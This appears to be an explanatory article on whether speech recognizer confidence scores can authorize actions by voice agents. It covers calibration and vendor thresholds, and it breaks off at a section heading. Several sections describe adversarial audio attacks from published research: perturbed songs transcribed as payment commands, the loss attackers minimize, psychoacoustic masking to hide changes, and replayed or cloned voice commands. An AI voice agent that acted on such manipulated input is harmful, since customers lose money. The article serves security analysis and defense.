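# Can speech recognition confidence be trusted to authorize actions when audio may be adversarial?

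## What does a speech recognizer's confidence score measure?

A speech recognizer is software that turns speech audio into text, called a transcript. Telephone menus, dictation programs and household assistants depend on speech recognizers, as do many voice agents, which are AI systems that take spoken input and can call tools, for instance to send an email or make a payment. Many recognizers also return a confidence score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that should estimate how likely the transcript, or a single word in it, is to be correct.

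Designers want confidence scores because recognizers still make mistakes, at a rate that varies enormously with the recording. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough word error rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on clean audiobook readings and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones. A program that acts on a transcript therefore needs some way to tell whether it is likely to be accurate. Usually, the program carries out the command when the score is high and asks again or refuses when it is low. This works tolerably well when background noise is the only problem. It is harder to say whether it still works when someone may have made the audio to deceive the system, and the answer depends first on what the score measures.

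### From a sound wave to a transcript

Suppose a customer says "pay Dana fifty dollars" to a banking assistant. The microphone measures air pressure, typically 16,000 times a second. Every 10 milliseconds, software takes a 25-millisecond window of these readings and computes the logarithm of the sound's energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces pitches roughly as human hearing does. A two-second command becomes about 200 columns of numbers, one for each window. These columns are called features, and in most current designs the rest of the recognizer receives nothing else.

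A neural network called the encoder turns the features into a sequence of vectors, each of which summarizes the sound around one moment. A second network, the decoder, then produces the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the decoder combines the encoder's vectors with the tokens it has already produced and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The English medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's publicly released recognizer, has a vocabulary of 51,865 tokens, so each step yields 51,865 raw scores. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

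p(token) = exp(raw score of that token) / sum of exp(raw score) over all tokens

After "pay Dana", the recognizer might assign a probability of 0.60 to "fifty", 0.35 to "fifteen" and the remaining 0.05 to all other tokens. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the audio contains, so even a slammed door or a burst of static produces a distribution in which some token ranks highest.

The recognizer must still choose one transcript. Taking the most probable token at each step can lead to a poor overall transcript, so many systems use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities. Jia and Van hamme (2026) explain in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* that beam search picks the best whole sequence, while a token's softmax probability compares it only with the alternatives at the same step.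 If a token ranks r-th at its step, r tokens, including itself, have probabilities at least as large as its own. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so the token's probability is at most 1/r. A second-ranked token in the winning transcript can therefore never score above 0.5, even when it is what the speaker said. Because genuine commands can get low scores, a very high threshold set for safety can reject them.

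### Where the number comes from

"Confidence" does not refer to a single quantity. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, Gillick, Ito and Young interpreted it as the probability that the recognized word is correct. Most later work tries to estimate the same probability, but the methods differ considerably.

Older recognizers started from Bayes' rule. Write X for the audio and W for a candidate sequence of words:

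P(W|X) = P(X|W) · P(W) / P(X)

An acoustic model supplies P(X|W), the probability of the sound given the words, and a language model supplies P(W), the probability of someone saying those words. The denominator, P(X), is the probability of the sound itself. It is the same for every candidate, so a recognizer can ignore it when picking the best one, and most did. Akyol and Erdoğan point out in *Filler Model Based Confidence Measures for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the resulting scores can rank candidates but cannot show how good the best one is in absolute terms. Omitting P(X) also removes the term that would indicate that a recording is strange.

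Akyol and Erdoğan approximated P(X) with "filler" models, which are recognizers that can string together any speech sounds, regardless of vocabulary or grammar. If the filler model fits the audio about as well as the recognized words do, those words deserve little trust. On a Turkish telephone service for questions about university courses, their best combination of features had an equal error rate of 24.32%. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it accepted about a quarter of the wrong words and flagged about a quarter of the right ones.

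Another remedy was to divide by a sum over the candidates the recognizer had generated. In an example from *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, by Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, the speaker said "I'm doing fine" and the recognizer produced ten candidate sentences, the most probable being "I do inside", at 0.16. A word's score is the total probability of the candidates that have it in a given position, so "by" as the first word gets 0.45 and "I" gets 0.34. The correct first word, "I'm", gets nothing because none of the ten candidates begins with it. This kind of score, usually called a word posterior, divides probability only among the candidates considered, so it can be high simply because the right one is missing.

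Most current recognizers are end-to-end models, meaning that one neural network maps audio to text without separate acoustic and language models. Here the cheapest confidence score is the softmax probability that the decoder has already computed. It belongs to a token, though, and a program that must decide about a payment wants one number for the whole command. Take the four tokens of the example, with one token per word:

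| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| Dana | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| fifty | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| dollars | 0.97 | −0.030 |

The logarithms add up to about −0.613, so their mean is −0.153, and the exponential of that mean is 0.86. This is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. It does not shrink merely because a sentence is long, but it is not the probability of any event. The model's probability for the four-token sequence is the product of the four numbers, 0.54. The lowest token probability is 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.875 and the median is 0.96. All five figures describe the same audio, model and transcript, but they differ in how clearly they show the uncertainty about the amount of money.

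Practice is also mixed. OpenAI's *Create transcription* offers token log-probabilities "to understand the model's confidence in the transcription". OpenAI's *Transcriptions* lists an average log-probability for each segment and advises treating the log-probabilities as failed if the average is below −1. A log-probability of −1 is a probability of about 0.37, so this threshold catches only gross failures, and the payment command would easily pass it. Jia and Van hamme compute a word's confidence as the mean over its tokens, but *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues, 2025) found that the minimum worked better for raw Whisper probabilities.

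The top probability also throws information away, because it ignores how the rest of the distribution looks. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, takes all of it into account. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, turn it into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, with V tokens in the vocabulary,

confidence = 1 − H / ln V, where H = −Σ p ln p

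Suppose the vocabulary has 1,024 tokens and the top probability is 0.60. If a single rival holds the remaining 0.40, the formula gives about 0.90. If the 0.40 is spread evenly over all the other tokens, it gives about 0.50. Entropy therefore distinguishes uncertainty between two tokens from uncertainty across the whole vocabulary, which the top probability alone cannot do. However, it is not well suited to the payment example, because a 60/40 split between "fifty" and "fifteen" still scores about 0.90. Laptev and Ginsburg get their best results by using a more sensitive variant of this formula and taking the lowest value in each word. On their audiobook tests, this was between 1.5 and 4 times better than the top probability at detecting incorrect words.

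The remaining approach is to train a separate model to predict whether each recognized word is correct. Researchers run a recognizer on speech that has a human transcript, align its output with the transcript, mark each recognized word as correct or incorrect, and train a small network, called a confidence estimation module, on those labels. Jia and Van hamme's module takes only the scores and ranks from beam search as input, and its token-level version has about 600 parameters.

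Aggarwal and colleagues instead used Whisper itself. They copied the model, replaced the decoder's last layer with one that outputs a single number per token, and fine-tuned the copy on roughly 1,700 hours of speech, giving it both the audio and the finished transcript. They measured the result by AUROC, which here describes how well a score separates right words from wrong ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On clean audiobooks, the large fine-tuned model reached 0.922, compared with 0.783 for softmax probabilities and 0.799 for a conventional confidence module. On dinner-party speech, the three figures were 0.898, 0.694 and 0.732. These improvements are large, so a developer who needs to find transcription errors should probably prefer a trained estimator to raw softmax.

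In all this work, a word counts as "correct" if it matches what a human transcriber wrote down. The label doesn't indicate who was speaking, to whom, or why. A word the recognizer leaves out has no score, so Jia and Van hamme exclude these deletions from their evaluations, as do Laptev and Ginsburg. If a customer says "don't pay Dana fifty dollars" and the recognizer drops the first word, every remaining word is correct and may rightly have a high score. Mangu and colleagues did include an explicit probability for "no word here", and some later confidence modules predict the number of deletions, but an ordinary list of word scores contains neither.

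### Calibration

A confidence score of 0.8 is useful to a decision-maker only if it has a definite meaning. The score should therefore be calibrated, so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) explains that a well-calibrated model should be correct about 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence.

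The standard test sorts a large number of recognized words into bins by their score and compares, in each bin, the average score with the share of words that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of words in each bin:

ECE = Σ (words in bin / all words) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose one bin holds 900 of 1,000 words, with an average score of 0.98 and 97% of them right, while a second bin holds the other 100, with an average score of 0.70 and only half of them right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.01 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. Although the ECE is only 2.9%, the average score in the second bin is 20 points too high, and that bin holds the words for which a system most needs an accurate score.

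On clean audiobook speech, Jia and Van hamme found an expected calibration error of 1.67% for word-level softmax confidence, but in the worst bin the score and the accuracy differed by 17.91 percentage points. Their trained module reduced the calibration error to 0.35% and the worst-bin gap to 8.17 points. They argue that the worst bin matters more when a few badly scored words can do harm. That seems right for authorizing actions, because the average mostly reflects easy words, which aren't the ones that lose people money.

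Low calibration error is not enough either. A recognizer that gets 95% of words right could return 0.95 for every word and have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish correct words from incorrect ones. Researchers therefore report AUROC alongside calibration.

Calibration also depends on the audio. Words scored 0.80 may be correct 80% of the time in one collection of recordings but not in another. Huo and colleagues, for instance, found that Whisper became increasingly overconfident as noise grew heavy. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* describes the company's scores as calibrated probabilities, so that about 93% of the words scored 0.93 are correct, but warns that with the wrong language model or an unfamiliar accent "the model can be confidently wrong". It also says that developers should not compare raw scores from different vendors.

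### How products use the score

The most common design has two thresholds. Nuance's *Using confidence scores*, documentation for building telephone services, gives the example of a form that asks for the caller's birthday. The system rejects any result below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it reads the date back and asks if it is correct, and above 0.75 it moves on to the next question. Amazon Lex, a service for building chatbots, supports a similar design. AWS's *Amazon Lex launches multiple transcripts and confidence scores support for speech input* (2022) describes a banking bot that asks for the name on an account. At moderate confidence the bot asks "Did you mean Michelle?", and at low confidence it asks the caller to repeat the answer. Lex has separate scores for the "intent", which in dialogue software means the type of request, not what the caller actually wants. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Using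 transcription confidence scores to improve slot filling in Amazon Lex* (2024), a repost from Amazon's own blog, gives numerical thresholds, with answers accepted above 0.9, confirmed from 0.6 to 0.9, and requested again below 0.6.

The choice of summary can change what the system does. If a developer applied the Lex rule to the command "pay Dana fifty dollars", a system using the median of 0.96 would send the payment without asking the customer to confirm it. With the geometric mean of 0.86 it would ask first, and with the product of 0.54 it would start over. Deepgram uses the median as the transcript-level score for streaming results from its Nova-3 model, and tells developers that a transcript can therefore pass a high threshold even when one name or number is very doubtful. It advises checking the critical words individually, which for a payment would mean at least the payee and the amount.

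Nuance's treatment of passwords comes closest to using the score for security. In its documentation, Nuance raises the minimum acceptable score from 0.5 to 0.75 for a form that asks for the caller's "unique password", in order to avoid a false acceptance. The higher threshold makes the recognizer less likely to mistake another word for the password. It does not stop a thief who knows the password and pronounces it clearly, and who may well score higher than an owner with a bad cold. The account's security therefore still depends on the password staying secret. Nuance does not consider the threshold sufficient even for preventing recognition errors. It notes that false acceptances remain possible however high the threshold, and recommends explicit confirmation before a system uses what the caller said.

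Google's documentation warns more bluntly that the score may be inaccurate. Google Cloud's *Specify word-level accuracy confidence levels* gives an example in which the transcript "how old is the Brooklyn Bridge" has an overall score of 0.98 and six word scores between 0.97 and 0.99. But the reference entry for the transcript-level field, Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative*, last updated in March 2026, describes the value as "not guaranteed to be accurate" and tells users not to rely on receiving one. A value of 0.0 in that field means that the service set no confidence, so a program would be wrong to read it as extreme doubt. For the company's latest generation of recognizer, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* lists word-level confidence as unsupported and says, "The API returns a value, but it isn't truly a confidence score." A developer who moves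 an old application to the new model could keep comparing that value with a threshold without noticing the problem.

### Adversarial audio

The discussion so far assumes that the difficulties come from accents, noise and similar-sounding words, none of which are deliberate attempts to mislead the system. Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker makes or delivers to get a voice system to do what they want, and it comes in two kinds.

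Perturbed audio is audio that an attacker has altered so that the recognizer outputs words a human listener does not hear in it. For example, people in a customer's kitchen might hear only a song, perhaps slightly scratchy, while the banking assistant on the counter transcribes it as "pay Dana fifty dollars".

An injected command does contain the words, but the user is not the one giving it. A visitor might use a phone to play an old recording of the user saying "pay Dana fifty dollars." A cloned voice would also work, as would a signal that the microphone picks up but people cannot hear.

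The money leaves the account in both cases, but a high confidence score is an error only for the song. A human transcriber would have written down the lyrics or nothing at all, so the recognizer's transcript is wrong by the ordinary standard, and a better estimator might in principle correct the score. The transcript of the recording is right, because the customer's voice does say those words and a human transcriber would agree with every one of them. A perfectly calibrated recognizer ought to return a score close to 1, so improving the score would not help the bank in this case.

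Authorization is the decision that a system may carry out an action on someone's behalf. The bank is asking whether a high confidence score is enough to authorize an action, or only enough to accept the transcript.

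## How can a recognizer be confident about words no listener hears?

Suppose the banking assistant transcribes the altered song in the kitchen as "pay Dana fifty dollars" with a confidence score of 0.98. This can happen without any malfunction, because the score reflects how far one transcript is ahead of the alternatives, and the attacker made thousands of tiny changes to the song to put that transcript ahead. Good calibration does not prevent this, because calibration is an average over ordinary recordings and an attacker can choose a very unusual one.

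### A comparison between transcripts

A recognizer's probabilities must add up to 1, so they only compare the options it has, and those options normally don't include the possibility that somebody manufactured the sound.

Many recognizers can output no text. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recognizer that assigns a letter, a space or a blank symbol to each fiftieth of a second of audio. The blank has a probability like any other label, and an attacker can raise or lower that probability. By adding sound to five-second clips of classical music without speech, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output sentences of their choice. The added sound was on average 20 decibels quieter than the music, or about a tenth of its amplitude. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence by adding sound more than 45 decibels quieter than the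 speech.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to generate images that a classifier would score highly. The images looked like static or abstract patterns, yet a network trained on handwritten digits labeled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. Their leading hypothesis is that such networks learn p(y|X), the probability of a label given the image, but not p(X), the probability of the image itself. The network has to assign every possible image a label, so an image can be far inside the region it labels "lion" without resembling any photograph of a lion.

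One remedy would be to estimate p(X) and discount the confidence when p(X) is low. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this, but the generative models of the time could not handle large images. Other evidence also casts doubt on this remedy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that a digit classifier based on a generative model misread 97.5% of the images they had altered to fool it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) cite later reports that generative models can rate images as highly probable even when the images are quite unlike the training data.

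Another remedy is to add a class for inputs made to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with this extra class and then bred new fooling images. With handwritten digits, they could still breed images that scored 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. With photographs, a single round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had apparently learned to spot the style of one image generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class. A class for "manufactured audio" might similarly catch audio made by the methods in its training data, but there is little reason to expect it to catch audio made by other methods.

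The rule that probabilities add up to 1 only partly explains this overconfidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases. They replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could reject all ten. This error rate fell to 68%, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 87.9%.

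### What the attacker minimizes

A targeted attack looks for a small change δ to the audio x that makes the recognizer output the target phrase, meaning the words the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner wrote this as one quantity to minimize, which in outline is

size of δ + c · [−log p(target phrase | x + δ)]

The constant c sets how much the phrase matters relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner had access to the model's internal parameters (white-box access), so they could calculate which adjustments to the audio would lower the total. The term in brackets is the same loss that engineers use to train a recognizer. Engineers adjust the network until the correct transcript of a fixed recording becomes probable, while the attacker adjusts the recording and leaves the network unchanged.

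The usual confidence scores come from the same probabilities. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo, a recognizer that produces its output step by step with a decoder. For a recognizer of this type, the loss is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the target phrase. With N tokens,

geometric-mean confidence = exp(−loss / N)

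The payment command had a loss of 0.613 over four tokens, which gives the earlier score of 0.86. If an attacker lowers the loss to 0.10, the geometric mean rises to 0.98 and the probability of the whole phrase to 0.90. At a loss of 0.01, the phrase's probability is 0.99. No token can be less probable than the whole phrase, so the minimum, median and average are also at least 0.99. The simple entropy score is at least 0.98 for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. A stricter summary is useful when a customer mumbles "fifty", but it doesn't help against an attacker who keeps lowering the loss.

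Carlini and Wagner noticed that minimizing this loss does more than a successful attack requires. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", the procedure still makes the "A" more "A"-like. Continuing the attack therefore tends to raise confidence even in the parts of the phrase that already match the target.

The connection is weaker for a separately trained confidence estimator, because its output does not appear in the formula. It might give a low score to a transcript that the recognizer rates as nearly certain. However, some estimators use only the recognizer's scores, which the attack has already changed, and an attacker who knows about the estimator can add its output to the objective.

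This matters mainly because listeners don't hear the new words. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong target phrases for each, and succeeded with every one. On average the change was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. The change is still often audible as noise. In a listening study by Qin and colleagues, listeners reported some noise in 66% of cases with clips made by this method, compared with 19% for untouched clips.

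Qin and colleagues then exploited masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. They penalized only the part of the change that rose above the masking threshold. Listeners reported noise in 23% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from clean audio. When people heard both the altered clip and the original, they chose the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but a bank customer has no original to compare. Standard speech features follow the mel scale but do not imitate masking, so the network can respond to sounds that people cannot hear.

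Qin and colleagues' attack made Lingvo output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 clips. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error. It was therefore more reliable at transcribing the attackers' sentences than the speakers' own, at least when the researchers fed in the audio as files.

### How tiny changes add up

A toy example shows how a change too quiet to notice can have such a large effect. Imagine a recognizer that chooses between only two transcripts, the target phrase and the true one, and does so by a purely linear rule. One second of audio contains 16,000 samples, each a number between −1 and 1. The recognizer multiplies every sample by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a total z, which it converts into a probability:

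p(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Let the average absolute weight be 0.3, and let the target phrase start with a probability of 0.01, so that z = ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595. The attacker changes every sample by the same small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. All 16,000 changes then push z in the same direction, and z rises by

ε × 0.3 × 16,000 = 4,800 ε

| Probability the attacker wants | Required z | Increase in z | Change per sample |
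|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.595 | 0.00096 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 9.190 | 0.0019 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 11.502 | 0.0024 |

Even the largest of these changes is about 0.25% of a sample's maximum value. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes a change only 2.5 times as large as reaching even odds does, an increase of 8 decibels. Much less likely phrases are also feasible targets. If a phrase's initial probability were 1 in 10³⁰, reaching even odds would take a change of about 0.014 per sample.

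Random noise of the same size barely changes z, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.3, random changes of plus or minus 0.00096 typically move z by about 0.04, whereas the attacker's changes move it by 4.6. A recognizer can therefore handle hiss well and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

The formula comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who pointed out that the total effect grows with the number of inputs even if no single change gets larger. Real recognizers are not linear, and how far the argument applies to them is disputed, as discussed below.

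### Why recalibration does not remove the problem

A recognizer can be well calibrated and still have this weakness. Suppose 100,000 words scored 0.99 in ordinary use and 99,000 of them were right. Now add ten altered songs, each transcribed as the four-word payment command, with every word wrong and scored at 0.99. Accuracy among words with that score falls from 99.00% to 98.96%, a difference that an ordinary calibration test would hardly register, even though accuracy on the ten songs is zero. Calibration guarantees accuracy only on average over the ordinary mixture of recordings, and the attacker does not pick recordings from that mixture at random.

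Engineers often correct overconfident networks with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test recordings. In the toy example, this replaces z with z/T. If the bank's assistant acts at a confidence of 0.99, setting T to 2 raises the required z from 4.595 to 9.190, and the attacker has to change each sample by 0.0029 instead of 0.0019. The target phrase still overtakes the true one when each sample changes by 0.00096.

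Temperature scaling also lowers the scores of genuine commands. A customer's command that used to score 0.99 now scores 0.91, so the bank must either turn that customer away or lower its threshold to 0.91. If it lowers the threshold, the attacker again needs only 0.0019. Any recalibration that changes the scores but keeps their order has this problem. If a genuine command and an altered song have the same score before recalibration, they will have the same score afterwards.

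Averaging the predictions of several networks is another common way to reduce overconfidence. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with twelve digit classifiers, and the combined classifier still misread 91.1% of images designed to fool all twelve together. Training on attacked images worked better, cutting one classifier's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was 81.4%, so the attacks that still worked would often have passed a confidence threshold.

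### Why do such small changes work?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Researchers still disagree about why they exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, find no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, calls their origin an open area of research. The attack objective is linked to confidence whatever the cause, but the prospects for a fix depend on what the cause is. Most of the evidence comes from images.

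**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear toy example. Engineers prefer nearly linear components because they are easier to train. In support, altering images with a single step calculated as if the network were linear made one digit classifier misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function network, whose confidence fades with distance from patterns it has learned, misread 55.4% of the altered images, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. Confident error is therefore not inevitable. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that these networks generalize poorly, and they had difficulty training deeper versions.

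Later tests went against the strict version of this theory. If the network were linear between an image and its altered copy, both would lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs over which the network's output follows a single linear formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. In speech, Carlini and Wagner found that a single linear step could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell at first and then leveled off. Attacks that recalculated the direction many times did succeed. The more modest claim that many small effects can add up still seems to hold, even if the route to the target phrase is not straight.

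**Predictive features that people do not use.** Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. For an image x with a label y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is non-robust if an attacker making the worst small change δ to each image can reverse that agreement:

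E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] < 0

Training a network only for accuracy does not favor features that people can see. If a faint texture predicts the label "cat" as well as an ear does, using it improves accuracy just as much.

To test this, they altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, relabeled each one with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. A training picture might clearly show a dog to a human viewer but be labeled "cat". When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network still classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly in a task with ten classes. In a stricter version, all pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lower the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 43.7%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must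 have contained real information about the classes, which linearity alone does not explain.

The two theories are compatible, since a network could add up thousands of weak but useful clues in a roughly linear way. But the features theory cannot explain every case. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

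Nguyen and colleagues used static to show that an input can get a high score without resembling the training data. Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about this for ReLU networks, a common type that applies a different linear formula in each of a finite number of regions. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each class's score changes along a straight line with a different slope, so the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature delays this but doesn't prevent it.

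The theorem does not apply directly to images or audio, because pixel values and audio samples have a maximum. It also cannot explain by itself why a tiny change works, since the altered input stays close to the original. Still, the two problems appear to be connected. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier of small color photographs to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise its confidence, but did not train it on attacked photographs. Its average confidence on attacked photographs fell from 1.000 to 0.633. The AUROC for telling genuine photographs from attacked ones by confidence rose from 0.034, where the attacked ones almost always scored higher, to 0.512, which is about chance. With photographs of house numbers it reached 0.778. Such training can lower false confidence, but confidence was still useless for detecting attacks on the first set of photographs.

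A network often represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An ordinary input activates few features, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that it adds up. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training minimizes the average interference, which leaves the worst case for an attacker to find. Calibration leaves much the same gap, because it also measures average behavior on ordinary inputs.

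Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on an artificial task. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all features separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. In an image classifier that squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, the interference pattern predicted the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause. Elimadi connects superposition with the features theory by arguing that training on attacked inputs makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

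In speech, small changes almost certainly add up too, since an attacker can adjust 16,000 numbers in each second of audio. Strict linearity does not carry over, at least for attacks that target a chosen phrase. Superposition plausibly does, because Whisper's medium model has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens using vectors with 1,024 entries, but Stevinson and colleagues did not test speech recognizers.

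The evidence from speech for the features theory is indirect. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Carlini and Wagner's objective to alter recordings of 109 speakers toward 16 target phrases. They found that the changes had phonetic tendencies, such as vowels drifting toward the neutral vowel in "about". This suggests that the attack exploits some speech-like patterns, not just random quirks. But it is much weaker evidence than the test by Ilyas and colleagues. The equivalent test for speech would be to train a new recognizer on altered clips labeled with their target phrases and see whether it could transcribe ordinary speech.

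None of these theories gives a reason to expect that adjusting the confidence score afterwards would be enough. They suggest changing the data, the training or the network's design instead.

### Attacks that stop early

Continuing an attack raises the recognizer's confidence, but an attack can succeed while the score is still low. The recognizer outputs the target phrase as soon as it is more probable than any alternative, and when there are many alternatives, that probability can be small. A token with probability 0.34, for instance, beats two others with 0.33 each. Whole phrases can win with far lower probabilities. In one example from Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech output the target phrase once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a phrase probability of about 0.00005.

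An attacker who wants the quietest possible change has a reason to stop once each target letter is the most probable one. Carlini and Wagner designed a second loss that drops to zero for a letter at that point, so the procedure gains nothing by making the letter even more probable. This made the average change quieter, from 31 to 38 decibels below the speech. However, the attack was only guaranteed to work on a recognizer that takes the most probable label at each moment. Beam search often produced a transcript that was close to the target but not identical.

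Attacks that change the audio as little as possible are also fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech could remove the target phrase from the transcription of their minimally altered clips. To make a clip that survived such noise, they generated what they call a high-confidence adversarial example, which had about 10 decibels more distortion. A low confidence score on an attacked clip may therefore reflect the attacker's preference for a quiet change, and an attacker who has to pass a confidence threshold can choose a louder one.

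## How confident have recognizers been when they were wrong?

An attacker can keep altering a song to raise the recognizer's confidence, or stop at a quieter change that leaves confidence low, so we can't predict the score from theory alone. Only a few experiments have measured it. They tested different kinds of systems and used different scores, so their results are hard to interpret unless we know what each score measures.

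### Confident mistakes without an attacker

Recognizers make confident mistakes even when the audio is not adversarial. To measure how often, Huo and colleagues mixed noise into recordings of 400 sentences and transcribed them with Whisper's medium-sized English model. The noise had the average spectrum of speech and rose and fell in loudness as speech does, but contained no words. They tested every sentence at 29 noise levels, from +10 decibels, where the speech had ten times the power of the noise, to −18 decibels, where the noise had about 63 times the power of the speech.

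They recorded the softmax probability of each token in the transcripts and checked whether the token was right. They called a wrong token overconfident if its probability was at least 0.7, a cut-off they chose themselves. Before counting, they discarded transcripts that looked entirely made up, using warning signs such as a low average log-probability. A simple check of this kind would therefore have missed the remaining mistakes.

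| Speech level relative to noise | Tokens wrong and scored at least 0.7 | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Across the whole range from −18 to −5 decibels, which covered 25,450 tokens, 11.1% were overconfident before recalibration and 6.6% afterwards.

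These are percentages of all tokens. The error rate among tokens that scored at least 0.7 must have been higher, because the same errors are divided among fewer tokens. If half the tokens in the heaviest noise scored that high, about 45% of those were wrong. Even in mild noise, if one token in twenty is confidently wrong and errors are independent, a four-token payment command has a 19% chance of containing at least one such error. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

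Huo and colleagues recalibrated the scores by training a small classifier to flag tokens that were probably overconfident. They applied temperature scaling only to those tokens, with a second small network choosing each temperature. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 in heavy noise, but raised it from 0.038 to 0.076 between −5 and 0 decibels. The equal error rate for telling right from wrong tokens fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, although the method, unlike a single temperature for all tokens, can change how tokens rank by score and so could in principle separate them better. The classifier found roughly 70% of the overconfident tokens, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident.

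The classifier was also trained on the same type of artificial noise that Huo and colleagues used in the test. An altered song would be quite unlike that noise, so there is little reason to expect the same improvement under attack.

Unlike in an attack, nobody chooses the mistakes that noise causes. Noise might lead a recognizer to hear "fifteen" as "fifty" with high confidence, but it is very unlikely to turn a song into a complete payment command.

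### Attacks that lowered confidence

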